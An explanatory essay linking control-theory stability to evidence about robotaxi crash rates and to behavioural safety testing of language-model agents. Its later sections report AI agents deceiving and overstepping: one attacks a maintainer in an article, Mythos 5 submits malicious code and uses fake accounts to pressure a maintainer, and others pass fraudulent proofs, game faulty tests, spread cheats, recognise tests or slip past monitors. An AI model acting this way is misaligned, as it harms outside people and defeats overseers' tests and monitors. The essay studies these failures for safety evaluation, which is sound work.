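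The industrial adaptive controllers support his view, but the counterexamples fit it less well. Doyle used algebra on a two-state plant to show that adjustments recommended by experts were harmful. An operator watching the drifting loop would have seen a good output until shortly before the loop failed. In both cases, an analyst found the weakness by rigorously working out what would happen if a premise were slightly wrong, which can warn of a failure but does not guarantee stability.

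In *Structured Uncertainties*, Recht (2026) gives his own example of mathematics correcting intuition. The example is a machine with two coupled loops, such as the temperature and pressure controls of an espresso maker. In his numbers, the system looks safe against errors up to a factor of 2 if both channels err by the same proportion. But if an error can also leak from one channel into the other, a leak of 0.004 is enough to make the system unstable. An engineer who checked only for proportional errors would miss this and report an ample margin.

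Simulation has the same weakness as proof when both use the same equations. In *Reticulating Splines*, Recht (2026) describes robot developers who train and test a controller on a simulator, often randomly varying friction and masses, before running it on the hardware. This variation covers only the quantities they thought to vary. Recht writes that a model has to be "perfect in exactly the right places", and that engineers usually cannot know beforehand where those are.

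Recordings from a real machine may not show whether it will stay stable when the controller's gain changes. Suppose the temperature error in one shower follows x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), and in another it follows x(t+1) = 1.5·x(t) + 2·u(t), where u is the bather's adjustment of the tap. Under the rule u = −0.5·x, the error halves at every step in both showers, so the same starting error produces identical records. If the bather raises the gain from 0.5 to 1.5, the first shower still settles, but in the second each swing is 50% larger than the last. No amount of data recorded at the old gain could distinguish the two showers. The bather would have had to turn the tap now and then just to see what happened. Åström wanted adaptive controllers to add test signals of this kind.

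## Driverless cars and evidence from miles driven

The software in a driverless car is an AI controller whose plant includes the other drivers. Doyle could write down his plant in two equations, but nobody can do that for a city street, so developers support their safety claims mainly by counting crashes. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has published the most evidence. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), no other major robotaxi operator voluntarily releases its driverless mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

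### Counting crashes against a human benchmark

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It multiplies those miles by the crash rate of human drivers in the same places to get the number of crashes humans would have had over that distance. It then compares that number with its own crash count, regardless of who was at fault.

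| Outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals come from the exact Poisson method, which gives the range of underlying crash rates that fit each count. The intervals reflect chance variation in Waymo's count but not uncertainty in the human benchmark.

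The results depend heavily on the choice of human benchmark. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while its cars have 0.67 and 0.56. Because human crash rates differ this much between cities, Waymo uses police records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury crash rate because roughly 32 percent of human injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would be about 74 percent.

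Another possible bias is that driverless cars often travel empty, with nobody inside to get hurt. Using federal crash reports from all operators, Jang (2026) found in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that 52 percent of driverless crashes involved an empty car. In a sample of 167 more serious crashes, someone was injured in 44 percent of those with an occupied car and 28 percent overall. On those figures, if every Waymo had carried passengers, Waymo might have had about 1.6 times as many injury crashes. Applying that factor and dropping the reporting correction would still leave a reduction of about 59 percent. Waymo also points out that airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and its reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

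The reduction is uneven across crash types. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. They had 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. But they had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, and these make up almost half of the injury crashes that remain. In most of them, another vehicle may have hit the Waymo car from behind. In the rear-end crashes that Jang examined, driverless cars were hit about eight times for every time they hit someone, while human drivers do both equally often. This comparison would understate the driverless cars' responsibility if their abrupt braking caused some of the crashes, but Jang found no sign of this.

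### What outsiders have found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took Waymo's crashes from federal reports and kept only those that a human driver would typically report to the police. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, based on nearly 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower for these crashes and 81 percent lower for injury crashes, the latter close to Waymo's own figure.

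The results by city agree less well. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the institute found 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's figure for San Francisco is a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes. Both San Francisco figures can be right, since they cover different years and one includes many minor collisions. Anyone quoting a percentage should therefore specify which crashes it includes.

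Insurance claims are a useful check because they depend partly on who was to blame. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that the insurer Swiss Re conducted with Waymo. The study found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than among human drivers. Compared with drivers of recent car models, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent.

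The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, requires operators to report crashes but doesn't rank operators by safety. One of its analysts, Espeland (2026), presented 1,493 crashes from four years and warned that "no safety claims are being made". Crash counts rise with miles driven, so a safe company with a large fleet can report more crashes than a dangerous one with a small fleet.

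### Tests before release

A company can accumulate road miles without a driver only after it releases its software, so it has to base the decision to release on other evidence, including simulation and closed-course tests. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and substituted its software for one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But human drivers had caused all these crashes, so the exercise could not reveal mistakes that only software would make.

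Such tests can quickly expose a weak system. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assessed Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The system showed 6 of the 14 skills they tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as an average human driver. A few thousand miles are enough to establish a rate that high, but establishing the rate of rare failures takes far longer.

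### Deaths and the 275 million miles

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out how much driving would be enough. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/n rule, with a mile as the trial, showing with 95 percent confidence that a fleet does no worse than human drivers takes this many miles without a death:

n = 3/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

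In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to demonstrate their safety by the number of deaths. Google's fleet then had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety this way by test-driving before release.

In June 2026, Waymo's total was less than 4 million miles short of the 275 million threshold. Earlier in the year, Waymo said its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week, so the total would have passed the threshold in July and reached about 360 million by early December. But that threshold applies only if nobody has died, and it rises to 435 million miles with one death and 578 million with two. *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (CBS News, 2026) reports that in August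 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's method would include that crash because it counts crashes regardless of fault.

The RAND benchmark also doesn't closely match robotaxi driving. It covers freeways, rural roads, trucks and motorcycles, and it counts deaths, while Waymo counts how many of its vehicles are in crashes. A two-car crash that kills one person adds one death to the national total but involves two vehicles, so the human rate on Waymo's measure would be higher than the rate of deaths. Waymo has published a separate benchmark for fatal crashes but says it hasn't driven enough miles to use it.

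There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars have been in far fewer injury crashes and serious-injury crashes on city streets than human drivers. The evidence is also good for crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, where the reductions range from 82 to 93 percent. It remains weak for deaths, and for driving on freeways and in snow. Kalra and Paddock found that estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, if the rate is close to that of human drivers. At 4 million miles a week, that is about 42 years.

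### One failure in a billion hours

Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini, argued in 1993 that testing could not establish the failure rates expected of aircraft software. Whether their argument applies to cars depends on the failure rate to be demonstrated. At 25 miles an hour, the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles is about one death in 3.7 million hours. Butler and Finelli called a system ultrareliable if it failed less than once in ten million hours, so human driving falls just short. A fleet can drive the 11 million hours that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires, but the aircraft standard requires three billion failure-free hours. That is 75 billion miles, or about 360 years at 4 million miles a week.

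The 1993 result therefore rules out claiming from mileage alone that a driverless car is as safe as an airliner, but it does not rule out comparing the car with a human driver. The result still applies before release, when a developer has simulations and perhaps a few million supervised miles.

Even if each release fixes faults and the failure rate keeps falling, reaching a very low rate can take far too long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to under 0.1 percent as its developers removed bugs. If that trend continued all the way to one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

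### The school-bus software

All of these calculations assume that the system doesn't change. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a message from Lorenzo Strigini that makes this point about the RAND figure. Waymo's software does change, and a 2025 update introduced a fault that earlier versions had not shown.

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. Waymo's software had a feature that kept its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on. Waymo gave this explanation in its recall notice to the regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The feature had not caused this problem before the prediction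 method changed.

Waymo broadly deployed the release in mid-September and later traced the first known case to 22 September, the same day a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025) and judged earlier incidents likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. Waymo decided on a fix on 30 October and installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritized getting out of a bus's way over staying stopped. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

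The fix did not end the violations. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo correctly stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, says that five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus. The remote worker is part of the feedback loop, so a test of the driving software alone would not have caught this failure.

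In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymos over school bus safety violations. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said its software fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency has not yet established whether the fix was inadequate or the later incidents had other causes. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

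Crash statistics could not have revealed this fault, because it caused no crashes. Waymo's monitoring, news footage and the schools revealed it, including an Austin school district that documented 19 violations. As with the X-15's two losses of roll control, whether these events counted as failures depended on the specification.

The pooled figures could also obscure a more dangerous update. If one release had injury crashes at the human rate for ten million miles, it would add about 31 to Waymo's total of 183, and the overall reduction would fall only from 82 to 79 percent. Waymo pools its releases because splitting the miles would reduce statistical power, and notes that researchers do the same for features such as automatic braking.

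Some claims can still be tested when the miles are divided by software release. The August release and its successor were eleven weeks apart. At 4 million miles a week, a release used for eleven weeks would cover 44 million miles. Human drivers would have about 166 injury crashes over that distance, including about 9 with serious injuries or deaths, so an analyst could detect a large improvement in either rate. At the national rate, only about half a death would occur over the same distance, too few for an analyst to show from one release that it was better than human drivers at avoiding deaths.

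### Situations the fleet seldom meets

A large total of miles driven can still include few encounters with a particular danger. In the table, a fleet has handled every encounter with a danger without failing. The last two columns give the 95 percent upper bound on its chance of failing the next time, assuming the encounters are independent.

| Miles between encounters | Encounters in 271 million miles | Bound from all miles | Bound from one release of 44 million miles |
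|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2,713 | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 1 million | 271 | 1.1% | 6.6% |
| 10 million | 27 | 10.5% | 53% |

Waymo's other recalls in 2026 concerned situations like these. NHTSA describes an April update that restricted driving in bad weather because cars could slow down and then enter standing water on faster roads. Another recall concerned cars that could drive at speed into closed freeway construction zones. In November, Waymo issued two more, for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of its vehicles. California had barred the company from its freeways a few days earlier, according to *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026). The published crash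 comparison leaves out freeways, so its low injury rate was not evidence that the cars were safe there.

Simulation can supply more examples of a rare situation, but only if someone has thought of it and can model how people behave in it. For example, developers can easily add flooded roads after a car has driven into one, but they might not think to do so before.

### Regression tests and human drivers

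Developers can reasonably reply that they do not treat each release as a new and unknown car. They run regression tests, which repeat situations that earlier versions handled correctly, and can add every newly discovered failure to the set. Waymo says that it evaluates each candidate release against acceptance criteria and explains in a written safety case why the result is safe enough. Its record somewhat supports this process. The reduction in injury crashes was 80 percent after 7.1 million miles and 82 percent after 271.3 million, and the second figure covers many releases. If the company keeps updating the same way, the next release will probably be about as good.

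That is evidence about a typical release, but the school-bus fault came from an unusual one. Any tests Waymo ran on the August release did not stop it from reaching the fleet. The fix also passed validation before deployment, and NHTSA is now asking whether it was adequate. Regression tests can catch faults only in behaviour that someone has included in the test set.

The other reply is that nobody has proved a human driver safe. A licence test lasts less than an hour, and five human drivers passed the same bus in Austin. Jonathan Adkins, head of GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, complained in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human* that people expect driverless cars to be "flawless while quietly accepting a human driving record" that includes tens of thousands of deaths. He has a point about standards. If the purpose is to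 reduce injuries, a car that has far fewer injury crashes than the drivers it replaces doesn't need a proof first, and waiting for one would mean more injuries.

The record of human drivers predicts future crashes better than the record of driverless cars does. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, and the population of drivers changes slowly, so last year's crash rate is a good guide to this year's. Human drivers also make different mistakes from one another. Waymo, by contrast, replaced the software in more than 3,000 cars within twelve days, and any fault in the new version would have been in all of them.

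## Language-model agents and evidence from behavioural tests

Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers by crashes per mile, since crashes usually leave a record. Language-model agents have no natural unit like the mile. One agent may spend ten minutes correcting a spreadsheet while another works for days on a large program. Evaluators must also define failure before they can count failures. Developers still make safety claims when they release these agents, based mostly on tests of the agents' behaviour.

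### The loop around a language model

A language model reads text and produces more text. To turn it into an agent, developers add a program that carries out the commands the model writes, such as commands to open a file or visit a website. The program adds each result to the text, and the model reads the longer text before writing its next command. In control terms, the model is the controller and the plant is everything its commands can affect.

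The plant can include people. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, recounts a case in which the maintainer of a software library rejected an agent's contribution, which in control terms was the error. The agent's correction was to publish an article attacking him to make him reverse the decision.

The plant can also include other agents. Google DeepMind ran 100 agents on mathematical proofs, and one of them found a way to get fraudulent proofs past the automatic checker. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the platform put every accepted proof into a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones.

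An agent's errors can also return to it through its memory. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task it summarises its work and continues from the summary, a step developers call compaction. If a wrong conclusion gets into the summary, the model later reads it as fact, often without the evidence that could have corrected it.

### What a developer claims at release

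Developers publish their claims in a system card, a document about a new model and the tests it went through. By 1 September 2026, Anthropic had published one for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the card is over 200 pages long, and the two are the same model, except that Fable has added classifiers (filters for dangerous uses).

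Anthropic writes in the card that the pair has the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it has released. It rates the risk from automated AI research as low because the model remains well below the level of Anthropic's human researchers and engineers. It adds that outside testing by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, was consistent with this. On alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as its developers and users intend, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low".

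The rating had been "very low" for the previous model, Mythos 5. Anthropic (2026) first printed "low" in the summary of that model's card, then corrected it to "very low" on 25 June to match a later section. About a month after the correction, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during a government test. Anthropic says it returned to "low" because it became less certain after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

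These ratings are not failure rates, so no number of clean runs could confirm or refute them. They changed because tests built to measure hacking skill happened to expose the misbehaviour that led Anthropic to revise its view of alignment.

Capability tests like those measure what a model can do with a given amount of computing power. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reports in *Updates on AISI's work* that raising the usual limit on computing power changes how capable an agent appears. A report that a model is "well below" human researchers should therefore include the limit used in the test.

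Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, has the statistical limits that Kaur calculated for 520 prompts. It also tends to focus on attacks. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, in which somebody hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. That is good evidence about resistance to such attacks, but an agent can pass the benchmark and still do harm that nobody asked for.

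Alignment audits address that second danger. Auditors put a model in invented situations where it could misbehave and watch what it does. UK AISI calls this a significantly harder scientific problem than measuring capability. Auditors usually search for situations that bring out bad behaviour, so finding it shows that it can happen but not how often users will encounter it.

Monitoring covers real use as well as tests, but it can only find incidents in the transcripts it searches. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. It had found them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this scan missed a set of transcripts, and that a fourth incident was found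 in August while staff were assembling records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. In all four, the model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the evaluation had been connected to the internet by mistake.

The length of a test also matters. Anthropic added a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of an earlier model, Mythos Preview. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour appeared only after the review, in monitored use, because long runs are hard to reproduce in a day. The drifting adaptive controller that Rohrs simulated took nine minutes to fail, so a shorter test would also have missed the failure.

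### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 UK AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5. In the worst one, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into approving it. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the project did not accept the code and that UK AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

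The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the usual cyber safeguards. Cyber Daily reports that a configuration error left the task with no apparent solution, and that the institute had not thought a model with alignment training needed instructions against deceiving people. So the testers had left a limit on deception out of the specification and set a task that pushed agents towards deceiving people.

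Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in about one in five runs of this challenge, while Anthropic's first scan had found three incidents in 141,000 transcripts. The two figures don't conflict, because the models and situations differed, but an average over the larger collection would have been useless for predicting the rate here.

During the attack, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas", as though the testers had made them up. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute was unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real. If the model had only made a factual mistake, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

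The researchers took the summary the model would have been working from just before it submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The model continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access supplied all the responses, so nobody was at risk. They ran this experiment 25 times at each of nine levels, from no additions to all 16. Separately, they asked the model direct questions about the maintainer.

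After about four facts had been added, Mythos 5 stated more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 facts. Applying the 3/n reasoning in reverse to 25 attacks in 25 runs gives a 95 percent lower bound of 89 percent on the attack rate. The facts had not measurably changed that rate, but when Järviniemi and colleagues added a section explicitly ordering the model not to attack, it fell from 100 percent to 12 percent (3 of 25 runs).

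Mythos 5's explanations were also one-sided. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. The longer the model worked on the task, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence had not changed. A tester who asked only at the start would have got a more reassuring result than one who asked later.

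Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training which rewards finished tasks may encourage it, but they describe their evidence for that cause as indirect. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the wording of the question, and the gap was clear in three models when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

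They also ran a larger test with 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each agent tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. OpenAI makes the GPT models, and Anthropic makes the others.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
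| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two models scored zero, but one of them, GPT-5.5, stopped mainly because obstacles blocked it. By the 3/n rule, 500 clean runs would put its rate below 0.6 percent, but only in environments with similar obstacles. This bound also treats the runs as independent, which is generous because they repeated each of 100 scenarios five times. If the repetitions added no new information, the bound would be 3 percent.

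In June Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in tests of its behaviour, but in this test it attacked more than seven times as often (first and third rows). The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because Opus 4.8 ran out of reading space in 153 of its 200 runs and might have gone further. Still, a buyer with only the system card could not have known that the two models would behave so differently here.

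### When the model recognises the test

The figure in the table falls from 60 percent for Mythos 5 to 0.3 percent for its successor. But the newer Anthropic models also mentioned much more often in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation.

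The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts, concluded that tests before release predict behaviour in use poorly, and that some models can tell a test from real use. Suppose a model behaves well in every test it recognises. If it passes 300 tests but recognises 270 of them, only the other 30 provide evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 percent to 10 percent. If it recognises all 300, the tests provide no upper bound.

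Recognising a simulation can also distort the result in the other direction, because an agent that treats its surroundings as fake may do things it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so its 32 percent figure may overstate the danger. However, its attacks were out of scope even in the simulation, and models are sometimes wrong about whether their surroundings are real, as the July incident showed. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that 0.76 percent of the company's internal traffic contained signs of a model taking real work for a simulation. They recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has stated that nothing is real.

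More realistic tests should help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built test transcripts that models could not reliably tell from deployment. Keeping tests realistic may be difficult, because a capable agent can investigate its surroundings. In April 2026 UK AISI put an agent in a closed test environment and took steps to hide who was running the test. The agent still named the institute and identified one of the human operators.

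### A cheat that spreads between agents

Most of these tests examine one agent at a time, so they leave out the other agents that are part of the plant. Cheating is a good behaviour to study with several agents present, because it is common enough to measure. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that every model in one of its analyses had tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests, with no clear trend as models became more capable.

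Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break the instructions by writing code that produced the wrong answer needed to pass the test. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, six commercial models and some open ones.

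Agents built on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 percent of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions and whether the system had accepted them. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent then cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

The contrast between 7 and 94 percent overstates the effect of working with other agents, because the team instructions also said that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. Lone agents given that sentence and an empty record cheated in 30 of 68 cases, or 44 percent. The rate was also 44 percent when the record contained no accepted cheats, but it rose to 96 percent when the record contained one. This effect is still large, and it appeared in other models. One accepted cheat raised the rate from 9 to 86 percent in gpt-4.1 and from 17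 to 58 percent in gpt-5.6-terra.

Rejecting cheats did not always stop later agents from cheating. Vaid added an AI reviewer that approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, also cheated. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the faulty test. A warning from an honest teammate worked better if nobody had accepted the cheat yet. After one such warning, 20 percent of agents cheated, compared with 82 percent when the same warning came after someone had accepted the cheat.

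To test whether cheating could spread between agents, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that submitted honest work. Where the honest agents posted no warnings, the cheating rate among the remaining agents rose from 11 percent in the first round after the cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Where they posted warnings, the rate in that later round was 12 percent. Overall, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of agents without one.

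With these two rates one can do a rough version of what Nyquist did for amplifiers, which is to measure the response with the loop open and work out what happens when it closes. Let c be the share of ordinary agents who cheat in one round. A quarter of every agent's neighbours are planted and honest, so the chance that at least one of six cheats is 1 − (1 − 0.75c)⁶. In the next round the share is then

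0.02 + 0.42·(1 − (1 − 0.75c)⁶).

Starting from 11 percent, this gives 19, 27 and 33 percent, close to the 30 percent that Vaid observed. While cheating is rare, each cheat leads to about 0.42 × 6 × 0.75 = 1.9 more in the next round, so cheating spreads. If every agent had two neighbours instead of six, each cheat would lead to only 0.63 more, and a planted cheat would soon die out, even though no agent had become more honest.

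The calculation is only a consistency check, because both rates come from the same networks. It also doesn't explain the starting figure, since one cheater with six neighbours should have produced about 3 percent in the first round, not 11. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated, so the response depends heavily on the task.

This is only partly a property of the loop. A tester can measure how a single agent responds to a cheat by giving it a prepared record that contains one, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. A tester who gave the agent an empty record would miss the response. But even a perfect measurement of the response would not show whether a cheat will spread, because that also depends on how many agents read each other's work, which cannot be determined by testing one agent.

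Not every model behaves this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Anthropic's coding agent on it 200 times. No run copied the cheat, which puts the rate of copying below 1.5 percent for his project, but no run removed it either. Vaid also cites an experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the set-up.

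Evidence from real incidents is harder to interpret. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes undesired behaviour that seems to have spread among agents through a message board, but cautions that the agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. They might have cheated even without it. Vaid avoided this problem by choosing which agents saw a cheat.

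### What stability would mean for an agent

In the network, one number was enough to describe how much cheating there was. For an agent in general, the state is everything that affects what happens next, including the text the model has read, the files it has changed, and what the people it deals with know and want. A disturbance could be a misleading web page, a teammate's cheat or a task with no solution. One can write the loop down as

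x(t+1) = F(x(t), a(t), w(t)),

where x is the state, a the agent's action and w the disturbance. For a steam engine, Vyshnegradsky could write out F in two lines. For a software maintainer who receives a suspicious contribution, nobody knows F. The agent's side of the loop is peculiar in a different way. Its developer has every number in the model, which is far more than Watt knew about the friction in a governor, but there are too many numbers for anyone to derive the agent's behaviour from them.

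The intended state also needs a definition. It could be a set of states, such as all those in which the agent has touched nothing outside the permitted network. A single value like a set speed wouldn't work, because there are many acceptable ways to write a program. The agent would be stable if it stayed in the set after a disturbance, or returned to it. By this definition the loop around Mythos 5 was unstable in the July test. The lack of a solution pushed the agent out of the set, and none of the information about the maintainer brought it back.

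Some researchers want to use the methods of control theory as well as its vocabulary. In his 2025 position paper *Out of Control*, Elija Perrier argues that formal optimal control should be central to alignment research. He proposes dividing an AI system into layers, from the hardware up to the institutions around it, and specifying what people can measure and adjust in each. Part of the attraction is that engineers would have to state how a correction in one layer affects the others. In a 2025 essay about AI systems that help to build their successors, the AI researcher Beren Millidge similarly argues that small errors need not accumulate, and the first version need not be perfect, if developers can measure how far each version has drifted from what they intended and correct it before the next one.

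Feedback can do this, as Black's amplifier showed, but only with a good sensor. Black used resistors that hardly changed. The usual sensors for alignment, which are tests that a model may recognise and monitors that read its reasoning, are less dependable. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic found its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. The X-15's gain changer failed in a similar way when large commands hid the oscillation it was supposed to detect.

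A more basic objection is that language has no natural measure of distance, which stability theory needs to distinguish small disturbances from large ones. The number of changed words doesn't work as a measure because it doesn't track how much behaviour changes. In the replays, 16 additions to the summary left the rate of attack at 100 percent, but one more section cut it to 12 percent. In one of Vaid's experiments, 96 percent of agents copied an accepted cheat, but only 68 percent did when the record had an extra line about auditors later overturning the decision.

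Researchers could instead measure something inside the model. Vaid trained a probe, a simple detector applied to a model's internal activity, to recognise statements that cheating was allowed. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant having explicit permission, agents in a small open model scored 0.49 after seeing an accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without labels. The score at least rises with the kind of disturbance that matters, but the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, and the probe covers one behaviour in one model. To support a proof, researchers would also have to show how the score at one step determines the score at the next.

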